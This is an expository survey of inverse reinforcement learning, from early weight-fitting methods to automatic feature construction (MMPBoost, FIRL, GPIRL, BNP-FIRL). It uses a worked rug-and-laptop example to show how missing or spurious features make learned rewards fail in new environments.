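# Learning the form of a reward function in inverse reinforcement learning, and what happens when it is wrong

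## Fitting weights to a fixed list of features, 2000 to 2008

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward function it served. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem matters because people can do many tasks for which they cannot write a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down the right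 reward function for driving well.

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of inverse reinforcement learning for control engineering in 1964 and solved it for systems with one input, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the machine-learning version to Stuart Russell in 1998 and compares it with behavioural cloning, which copies the link from situations to actions without using a reward function. The usual argument for learning a reward function is that it transfers better. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that a slight change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless while the goal behind it stays the same. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,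 2026) is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

A learned reward transfers well only if it is correct or its errors are harmless. Between 2000 and 2008, researchers worked out how to fit the weights in a reward function after a person had chosen its features. Later work on choosing the features builds on their definitions and their guarantee.

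### States, policies and features

Most of this work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). The table gives the chance of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

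A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value available from every state. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert, the person whose reward the algorithm (the learner) is meant to infer. The learner receives the demonstrations and every part of the Markov decision process except the reward.

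A table with a separate reward for every state would be huge for any real task, and the demonstrations would leave most of it blank. So the early methods express reward through features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, an action or a whole trajectory: whether the car is in the middle lane, whether it has just hit something, how far the robot's hand is from a laptop. The reward is then a weighted sum,

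R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), or w·φ(s) for short,

where φ₁ to φₖ are the features and each weight w is the number that says how much its feature adds to the reward or takes from it.

The reward structure consists of the list of features in this formula and the rule that they combine by addition. A person chose this structure, and the methods of this period learned only the weights w from data. The structure determines the reward class, which is the set of all reward functions the method can represent. If the expert cares about something that is not on the list and that no combination of listed features can stand in for, the true reward is outside the class, however much data the method has.

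Writing the list of features can take effort. Slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot that had to carry a cup upright without passing it over electronics. Its reward used about 95 hand-written features, including histograms of distances to objects, the gripper's orientation, and a marker for whether an object was electronic, which someone had to think of beforehand.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

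*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) began with the easiest version of the problem, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the policy is exactly optimal. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which the policy is optimal. The derivation is short, and Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its core.

Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and the actions in each state are numbered so that the expert's choice is action 1. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ is the matrix under another action a. The vector V, which gives the value of the expert's policy in each state, satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

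The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would be better in any state. The agent collects R(s) in state s whatever it does next, so that term cancels from the comparison, and only the expected value of the next state matters: P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. Putting in the expression for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

with the inequality holding in each row, that is, for each state. Everything here except R is known. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions therefore yields 400 linear inequalities on 100 unknown rewards.

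A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of the constraints, because any matrix times a vector of zeros is a vector of zeros, and the constraints only require each entry to be at least zero. An agent with nothing to gain or lose has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal for it, including the expert's. The slides from Brown University (2024) note that the constraints leave the problem underdetermined and that R = 0 solves it for any policy. A constant reward also satisfies the constraints, because every state then has the same value and the two sides of the comparison are equal. Infinitely many other rewards satisfy them too, in addition to the true one.

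To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that maximises the margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours solutions that reward only a few states. With a cap on each reward, this becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes this program and the version for very large state spaces, which solves for feature weights instead of a separate reward for each state.

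The rule excludes zero, but it is a convention, and the expert's behaviour is no evidence that the true reward has the widest gap. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward in this setting is not identifiable, even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and then show how extra assumptions can help.

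### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that does as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is. This avoided the ambiguity because they didn't need to recover the reward.

They used a quantity called feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature when an agent follows a policy π:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

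The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are a list of k numbers, one for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights factor out of the expectation, and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any choice of weights. This means a learner can match the expert's value by matching its feature expectations, without knowing the expert's weights.

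The algorithm needs an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, which it gets by averaging over the demonstrations. It then goes as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
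4. Otherwise, run ordinary reinforcement learning with those weights as the reward, add the resulting policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 does the inverse reinforcement learning by finding a reward that would explain why the expert acted differently from all the policies tried so far. Geometrically, this is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points. When the loop ends, a designer can look through the collected policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's.

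The guarantee takes one line. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Then for any policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length and the first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The learner loses at most ε compared with the expert. If the expert is optimal, this loss is the learner's regret, meaning the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Arora and Doshi argue for measuring error in this way. Two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour, and two policies can differ in a single state where the right action decides whether the task succeeds.

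Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k/((1 − γ)²ε²). For the data, they showed that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula is very cautious. One of their experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, split into 64 blocks with one feature for each block, and γ at 0.99. The largest possible return is then 100. To come within 10 of the expert with 95 percent confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations, yet in the experiment a handful brought the learner close to the expert's performance. The same experiment contains an early measure of what structure is worth. When Abbeel and Ng told the learner in advance which blocks carried any reward, without saying how much, it needed fewer demonstrations.

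Their other experiment used a driving simulator. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm produced a recognisable version of each. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 in the careful style and +0.234 in the nasty one. The learned driving matched the demonstrations less closely in places. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32 percent. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is a comparison of feature expectations and the authors' own judgement of the videos.

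Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and they promise nothing about the weights. The feature expectations on both sides of the inequality come from the same environment, so matching the expert there gives no assurance about what behavior the weights will produce in a different one. The proof also requires the feature list to be complete, although they add that the loss grows only in proportion to the error when the listed features are slightly off. They end the paper by calling for methods that learn non-linear rewards and that construct and select features automatically.

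### Noisy choice and maximum entropy

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and then feature matching runs into an ambiguity of its own. No single optimal policy has the expert's feature expectations, so the learner has to mix policies, and many mixtures match equally well. Some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the data supply. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. For an environment where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

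P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z(w)

Here f is the path's feature count, the sum of the features along it. Z(w), the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

This is a case of Boltzmann choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1, and larger weights then have the same effect as a larger β. Economists had used the same formula, called logit, for decades, and Rawat and Rust trace how the two fields separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics. A behavioural model is an assumed rule linking a person's reward to their actions. Boltzmann choice is one such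 model, and exact optimality, as in Ng and Russell, is another.

With probabilities in hand, fitting becomes ordinary statistics. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-likelihood of one demonstrated path is w·f − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the feature count that the model expects on average, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

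(average feature count in the demonstrations) − (feature count the model expects).

The weight on motorways goes down if the demonstrations contain less motorway driving than the model predicts, and up if they contain more. When the outcome of every action is certain, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so following the gradient leads to the best fit. At that point the gradient is zero, so the model's expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. A large environment has too many paths to sum over individually, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected counts with one backward pass and one forward pass through the states. Where outcomes are uncertain, they used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

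The Boltzmann rule can give different probabilities when applied to whole paths than when applied to single actions. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions into a probability distribution over rewards, whereas other methods gave a single answer. Their model applied the rule to each action. Ziebart and colleagues objected to this, using the example of a small road map with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The rule gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole paths, but when applied at each junction it gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.

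They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The learner trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
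|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the other models was statistically significant, but small compared with what remained unexplained. Nearly half of the trips still differed from the prediction over more than a tenth of their length. The drivers may have been inconsistent, or they may also have cared about things outside the 22 features, such as a closed lane or the chance of a fare at the next corner. The likelihood treats both as noise. Rawat and Rust describe how econometricians base their models on the second explanation. They assume that the person chooses optimally using information the observer lacks, and that the choices look random only for that reason.

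### The rug and the laptop

A small example shows what happens to these methods when the list of features is incomplete. A person can cross a room by either of two routes. The short route has 4 steps, 2 of them on a rug beside a laptop. The long route has 8 steps and avoids both the rug and the laptop. The person dislikes walking, so each step has a reward of −1, and dislikes being near the laptop, so each step beside it has an additional reward of −5. The person doesn't care about the rug. The walk is short enough to ignore discounting.

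The short route costs 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 and the long one costs 8. With β at 1, the person takes the long route with probability

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975.

Suppose a maximum entropy learner has steps and rug on its feature list but no laptop. The penalty for a step is fixed at its correct value of 1, and the learner fits the penalty for the rug. Starting from a rug penalty of zero, it predicts that the person will take the short route 98 percent of the time and so average 1.96 steps on the rug per crossing. The person averages 0.005. The gradient raises the rug penalty until it reaches 5, where the gradient is zero. The learner then matches the true reward, with total penalties of 14 and 8 for the two routes and a probability of 0.9975 for the long one. It fits the data as well as the true reward does, and a million more crossings of this room would not change that. Abbeel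 and Ng's guarantee also holds here once the weights are rescaled, because the rug and the laptop cover the same steps in this room, which makes the true reward a weighted sum of steps and rug.

In room 2, someone has moved the laptop. The short route again has 4 steps, 2 of them near the laptop, but it doesn't cross the rug. The long route has 8 steps, 2 of them on the rug.

| Room and route | Steps | Near laptop | On rug | True cost | Learner's cost, rug at 5 | Learner's cost, steps only |
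|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, short | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Room 1, long | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Room 2, short | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Room 2, long | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The learner estimates a cost of 4 for the short route and 18 for the long one, so it takes the short one. The true costs are 14 for the short route and 8 for the long one, so it loses 6. The learner cannot detect this error from its own calculations, because it would predict with a probability above 0.999999 that the person also takes the short route.

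Room 2 is a transfer environment, meaning an environment other than the one where the person gave the demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem that rewards that fit the same behaviour can lead to different optimal policies, which may differ only in states the demonstrator never visited. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the same problem in new environments, so the problem has persisted beyond the early methods.

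Adding the laptop to the list is not enough by itself, because any penalties for rug and laptop that add up to 5 fit the demonstrations in room 1 equally well. The laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning that it is in the reward class but the demonstrations do not determine its weight. A learner that splits the penalty evenly, at 2.5 each, still takes the short route in room 2 and loses 6. It takes the right route only if it assigns more than 3.5 of the 5 to the laptop. Demonstrations from room 2 would fix this, because they fit only if the laptop's penalty exceeds the rug's by 5. The only pair that fits both rooms is 5 for the laptop and 0 for the rug.

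Suppose instead that the learner knows about steps only, with their cost fixed at 1. It puts the routes in room 1 at 4 and 8. The probability it gives to the person's usual choice is

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) = 0.018.

A sensible choice now looks like a mistake that should happen once in 56 crossings. If the learner can adjust β to improve the fit, the best value is β = 0, which models the person's choices as random. If it can adjust the reward for a step, it fits room 1 perfectly by setting that reward to +1.5, which implies that the person enjoys walking. That learner happens to take the right route in room 2, but in a room with neither rug nor laptop it would walk 8 steps when 4 would be enough.

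So a learner can attribute the effect of a missing feature to a correlated one, or the omission can make the person appear irrational. The same missing feature can cause first one error and then the other. If the learner with features for steps and rug gets the demonstrations from both rooms, the evidence about the rug cancels out, because the person seems to avoid it in room 1 and seek it in room 2. The best-fitting weight on the rug is zero, and under the fitted model the person's usual choice in each room has a probability of 0.018.

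### Kinds of error

Four kinds of error can make a learned reward wrong in this way, and the two rooms can illustrate each of them.

- A missing feature is something the person cares about that is not on the list, as the laptop was.
- A spurious feature predicts the person's choices in the data although the person does not care about it. The rug is one. It can do damage even when the list is complete, since the learner with both rug and laptop on its list could still put the cost on the rug.
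- The form is wrong when the right features are on the list but combine in the wrong way. Say the person minds passing the laptop at all, at a single cost of 10, however many steps it takes. A learner that charges 5 per step fits room 1 exactly. Offer it a 4-step route with one step near the laptop and a 10-step route without any, and it compares 9 with 10 and takes the short one. The true costs are 14 and 10.
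- The behavioural model is wrong when the person does not choose in the way the learner assumes. Someone who cares only about steps may take the long route in room 1 out of habit. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice and has the laptop on its list explains the habit as a dislike of laptops, and will walk 4 extra steps to avoid one.

A missing feature or a wrong form is reward misspecification if it leaves the true reward outside the reward class. A wrong behavioural model is behavioural misspecification, which can occur even when the class contains the true reward. The two are difficult to tell apart from behaviour alone. In room 1, for example, the person with the habit and the person who dislikes the laptop can leave the same record.

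## Building reward features from simpler ones, from 2006

Some preferences do not fit a weighted sum of the features people would naturally list. Suppose a driver likes to go fast but slows down near police cars, so that speeding has a reward of +1 on an open road and −1 near a police car, while driving slowly has a reward of 0 everywhere. With one feature for speeding and another for being near the police, a weighted sum adds the same amount for speeding in both places, so no weights fit this driver. The form of the reward function is wrong even though it uses the right features. Adding a feature that equals 1 only when the car is both speeding and near the police fixes this, with weights of +1 on speeding, 0 on being near the police and −2 on the combination.

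Speeding and nearness to the police are atomic features, simple properties that a person supplies. Combining them gives a composite feature, speeding while near the police. A person can write one composite by hand but cannot try every candidate. In a conjunction (an "and" statement), each atomic feature can be required, ruled out or ignored, so ten atomic features allow about 59,000 conjunctions. Starting in 2006, several groups published algorithms that build the composites needed to explain a set of demonstrations.

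### Adding a feature where the planner goes wrong

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, introduced MMPBoost in 2006. MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning. Ziebart and colleagues later compared their own method with maximum margin planning, among other methods, on the Pittsburgh taxi data.

Maximum margin planning works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. It looks for weights under which the demonstrated path costs less than any other path, with a bigger margin over paths that stray further from the demonstration. For one demonstration, the quantity to reduce is

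cost(demonstration) − min over all paths [cost(path) − loss(path)],

where loss(path) counts the places on a path that the demonstrator did not visit. The demonstration is one of the paths and has a loss of zero, so this quantity never falls below zero. It reaches zero only when every other path costs more than the demonstration by at least its own loss. An ordinary route planner can find the path that attains the minimum, which is the strongest rival to the demonstration.

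If the features are too crude, no choice of weights brings the quantity to zero, and the rival's route still differs from the demonstrator's. MMPBoost builds a new feature from that difference.

1. Fit the weights on the current features.
2. Run the planner to find the rival path.
3. Label every place on the rival path +1 and every place on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict the label of a place from its base features.
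5. Apply the classifier to every place on every map, add its output as a new feature, and go back to step 1.

The classifier uses base features to learn a rule for raising the cost of places on the rival path and lowering the cost of places on the demonstrated one. This rule applies to any map, whereas changing the cost of each place directly would correct only one map.

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost on routes that a person had drawn across an overhead photograph. The base features were the brightness of the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Maximum margin planning could only combine these features linearly, so it learned nearly the same high cost everywhere and planned straight lines. MMPBoost did much better on a region outside its training data, and the first new feature it built mostly detected roads.

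They also had an experienced operator drive a large off-road robot by remote control for several kilometres, and took 301 short examples from the record. The robot already had a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. MMPBoost started from that system's features and, after a few rounds, had a lower average loss than the tuned system. The comparison appears to use the same 301 examples that the method learned from, so it is better evidence that the method fit the operator's driving closely than that the learned reward would work elsewhere.

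The demonstrator can also be a program. A footstep planner for walking robots finds good routes but is slow, so Ratliff and colleagues had MMPBoost learn a cost map from the planner's output and used the map to guide the planner's search. For a two-legged robot, in the setting engineers commonly use, the search examined 11 times as many positions on average with an older hand-engineered guide as with the learned map.

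In 2009 Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell generalised the approach into a family of methods they named LEARCH. One version multiplies the cost of a place at each update instead of adding to it. This keeps costs positive, which many route planners require.

### Growing a tree of conjunctions

MMPBoost keeps every feature it starts with, which is a weakness when the list is long, and lists get long when people try not to leave anything out. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presented FIRL, an algorithm that starts from a large collection of atomic features and builds conjunctions of the ones that are relevant to the demonstrations. It begins with no composite features and alternates between two steps.

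The optimisation step gives each state its own reward by solving a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. The constraints require the reward to be consistent with the demonstrations, much like Ng and Russell's inequalities. The objective favours a reward close to what the current composites can represent. The reward can still differ from this where the demonstrations require it, and those differences show where the features are too coarse.

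The fitting step grows a regression tree that reproduces this reward. Each branch tests one atomic feature, such as whether a police car is within two car lengths, and each leaf holds a single reward for all the states that reach it. A leaf is therefore a conjunction of the test results on the path to it, and the leaves become the new composite features. The tree splits an old composite if its states now have different rewards, and it can merge two old composites if their rewards have become similar. The tree for the driver who slows down for the police needs only three leaves: slow, fast near the police, and fast elsewhere.

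If no branch tests an atomic feature, the reward does not depend on it. Levine and colleagues add that the finished reward can be used in any new environment where the atomic features still make sense.

A simulated three-lane highway gives the clearest comparison of FIRL with the earlier methods. Other traffic moves at speed 1, and the agent can drive up to four times as fast. Both experts drive fast, but the "lawful" expert does not speed in the right-hand lane and the "outlaw" expert does not speed near police cars. Levine and colleagues also gave MMPBoost a rough way of selecting features. These versions start with one feature, either the marker for speed 1 or the marker for the middle lane, and can add others only through the classifier. In the table, feature distance is the distance between a policy's feature expectations and the expert's.

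| Policy | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, from speed 1 | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, from middle lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
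| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The policy from maximum margin planning drives a short distance, slows to speed 1 and stays there, so its average speed is barely above the random baseline's. The policy from ordinary MMPBoost does the same. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features, which overwhelm the algorithm before boosting can help. They also point out that MMPBoost's classifier uses only two paths at a time, while FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space.

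The row for MMPBoost from speed 1 shows how the measures can mislead. Its lawful policy has exactly the expert's average speed, and its misprediction rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than FIRL's. Yet videos on a new stretch of road show it speeding in the right-hand lane at times, which is the one thing the lawful expert avoids, and its outlaw policy often speeds past police cars. Of the three measures, only the feature distance separates it clearly from FIRL. FIRL also mispredicts more than a fifth of the expert's actions. All the comparisons come from the paper that introduced FIRL, although MMPBoost was tried with a variety of settings and one version started from a feature known to be relevant.

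### Rewards as a Gaussian process

FIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so the tree grows extra leaves to make even one careless lane change optimal under the learned reward. In 2011, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, introduced GPIRL, which replaces the optimality assumption with the maximum entropy model of noisy choice and represents the reward as a Gaussian process instead of a tree.

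A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs go together. In GPIRL the inputs are feature values and the output is the reward. For two states with feature values x and y, the kernel is

k(x, y) = v · exp(−½ [λ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²]).

The number v sets the overall spread of the rewards, and each feature has its own relevance weight λ. Suppose two states differ by 2 on one feature and agree on all the others. If that feature's relevance weight is 0.01, the correlation between the states' rewards is 0.98, so the rewards must be nearly the same. If the weight is 1, the correlation is 0.14 and the rewards can differ freely. A feature with a weight of zero cannot affect the reward, so in this method the relevance weights represent the reward's structure.

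GPIRL chooses the rewards and the kernel together by maximising a sum of two terms,

log P(demonstrations | r) + log P(u, λ, v).

The first term, the behaviour term, sums Q(s, a) − V(s) over every state and action in the demonstrations. Q(s, a) is the reward in s plus γ times the expected V of the next state, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). V is a softened maximum, close to the best Q when one action has a much higher Q than the rest, and above it when several are about equal. Q − V is the log-probability of the action, so a small mistake by the demonstrator lowers the score slightly without ruling out any reward function.

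The second is the simplicity term. Here u is a list of rewards at a chosen set of points, K is the matrix of kernel values between those points, and, apart from a constant,

log P(u, λ, v) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(λ, v).

The first part penalises rewards that differ between points with high kernel similarity. The second part penalises kernels that are flexible enough to fit anything. The last part contains the sparsity penalty, −Σ log(1 + λ), where λ is a feature's relevance weight. It favours solutions that rely on few features. Two features with weights of 1 each incur a penalty of 1.39, while a single feature with a weight of 2 incurs 1.10. A further term stops the optimiser from pushing all the weights to zero, where the score would otherwise grow without limit.

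Working with K takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points, so Levine and colleagues used only the states on the demonstrated paths and some random extra ones, and computed the rewards elsewhere from the Gaussian process. A smooth kernel is also poorly suited to rewards that jump at a threshold. They therefore first passed each continuous feature through an S-shaped curve, and the algorithm learned where the curve rises and how steeply. The objective can have several peaks, so they restarted the search from random points to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor one.

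### Moving the objects

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30 percent chance of moving it in a random direction instead. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells that are within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in the remaining cells within 3 of outer colour 1, and zero everywhere else. The algorithms receive a yes-or-no feature for each inner and outer colour at each distance from 1 to 32. With two colours this makes 128 features, and the true reward depends on only two of them.

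With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the reward GPIRL learned led to behaviour as good as that produced by the true reward. This held when Levine and colleagues added more colours, which added more irrelevant features. Maximum entropy learning with a weighted sum of features could not represent the true reward. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the noisy demonstrator would have been optimal, so an error in the behavioural model became an error in the reward.

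They measured regret in the training grid and in four more grids with the objects in new places. Low regret in the training grid is weak evidence that a learner has found the reward's structure, because distances to fixed objects can identify individual cells. For example, only one cell in the grid may be 5 steps from a green object and 9 from a blue one. A learner can therefore use distances to objects of irrelevant colours to pick out the cells where the expert lingered, and its reward will fit well until the objects move. A reward built on the right two distances also works in the new grids.

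In a highway driving task, GPIRL learned from an expert that drives as fast as possible but stays at or below double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of the police. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than FIRL and maximum entropy learning on the training road, but much better on new roads. The older methods had learned passable rewards that relied on the wrong features, and testing only on the training road would have missed most of the difference. GPIRL also recovered this driving policy more accurately than the other methods from human drivers' demonstrations.

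A transfer test can reveal that a learner relies on a spurious correlation only if that correlation fails in the test environment. Objectworld places its objects at random, so a chance correlation between a colour and the reward rarely holds in a new environment. But if the laptop stood on the rug in every test room as well as in the training room, a learner that penalised the rug instead of the laptop would pass.

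The sparsity penalty does not help with that problem either. In room 1 the rug and the laptop cover the same steps, so the kernel depends only on the sum of their relevance weights, a + b. The penalty is log(1 + a) + log(1 + b) = log(1 + a + b + ab). For a fixed sum, this is smallest when a or b is zero, so the best solution uses only the rug or only the laptop, and the two score the same. A learner that uses only the rug walks past the laptop in room 2.

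### Sampling features and weights together

GPIRL's reward is hard to read because it consists of relevance weights and a table of rewards at chosen points. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim went back to explicit conjunctions and combined them with a model of noisy choice. Their method, BNP-FIRL, puts a prior probability on every possible set of composite features and samples sets that explain the demonstrations. With 128 atomic features, there are up to 3¹²⁸ conjunctions (about 10⁶¹), too many to check one by one.

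The prior amounts to a recipe for inventing a reward at random.

1. For each atomic feature, toss a biased coin to decide whether it can take part at all.
2. Assign the atomic features to composites one at a time. The first joins a random number of composites, α on average. The i-th joins an existing composite with probability n/i, where n is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts α/i new composites on average.
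3. For each atomic feature in each composite, toss a fair coin to decide whether the composite requires it or its negation.
4. Draw a weight for each composite.

Step 2 is the Indian buffet process, named after an analogy in which customers at a buffet tend to take the dishes that earlier customers chose. Here the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composites. The number of composites isn't fixed in advance, and new ones become rarer as the process goes on. The expected number of composites for M atomic features is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is about 5.4 when M is 128 and α is 1.

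Choi and Kim measure how well a reward explains the demonstrations using Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which the person makes a Boltzmann choice among actions based on each action's optimal value under that reward. The sampler starts with some set of composite features and weights and changes a small part of it at a time.

1. Redraw the coin that lets each atomic feature take part, with odds that depend on the prior and on how probable the demonstrations are with the feature in and with it out.
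2. Redraw each negation in the same way.
3. Redraw whether each atomic feature belongs to each composite that other atomic features have joined. Then propose a few new composites. If they make the demonstrations more probable, keep them. If they make the demonstrations half as probable, keep them with probability one half, and so on.
4. Propose a small change to each weight and accept or reject it by a similar rule that includes the prior on weights.

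After many rounds, the sampler visits rewards roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Choi and Kim average the sampled rewards and act on the result. They display the composite features from the single most probable sample, because features can't be sensibly averaged across samples that have different numbers of them.

Choi and Kim's version of objectworld gives each object one colour. The true reward is +1 within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2, −2 within 3 cells of colour 1 but not within 2 cells of colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. They used ten random training grids and tested each learned reward on ten more. When the demonstrations were optimal, BNP-FIRL had lower regret than FIRL and about the same as GPIRL. When the demonstrator acted at random 20 percent of the time, BNP-FIRL did better than both, which Choi and Kim suspect is because it models noisy choice.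 In one 32-by-32 grid, FIRL produced 21 features and BNP-FIRL produced four.

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, and colour 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | colour 3 not within 9 |

The first two are exactly the regions in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, a spurious feature. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy, so the ratio between the rewards in the bad and good regions matters more than the weights themselves. The true ratio is −2. The learned ratio is −2.2 in cells within 9 cells of a colour 3 object, and −1.2 in the others.

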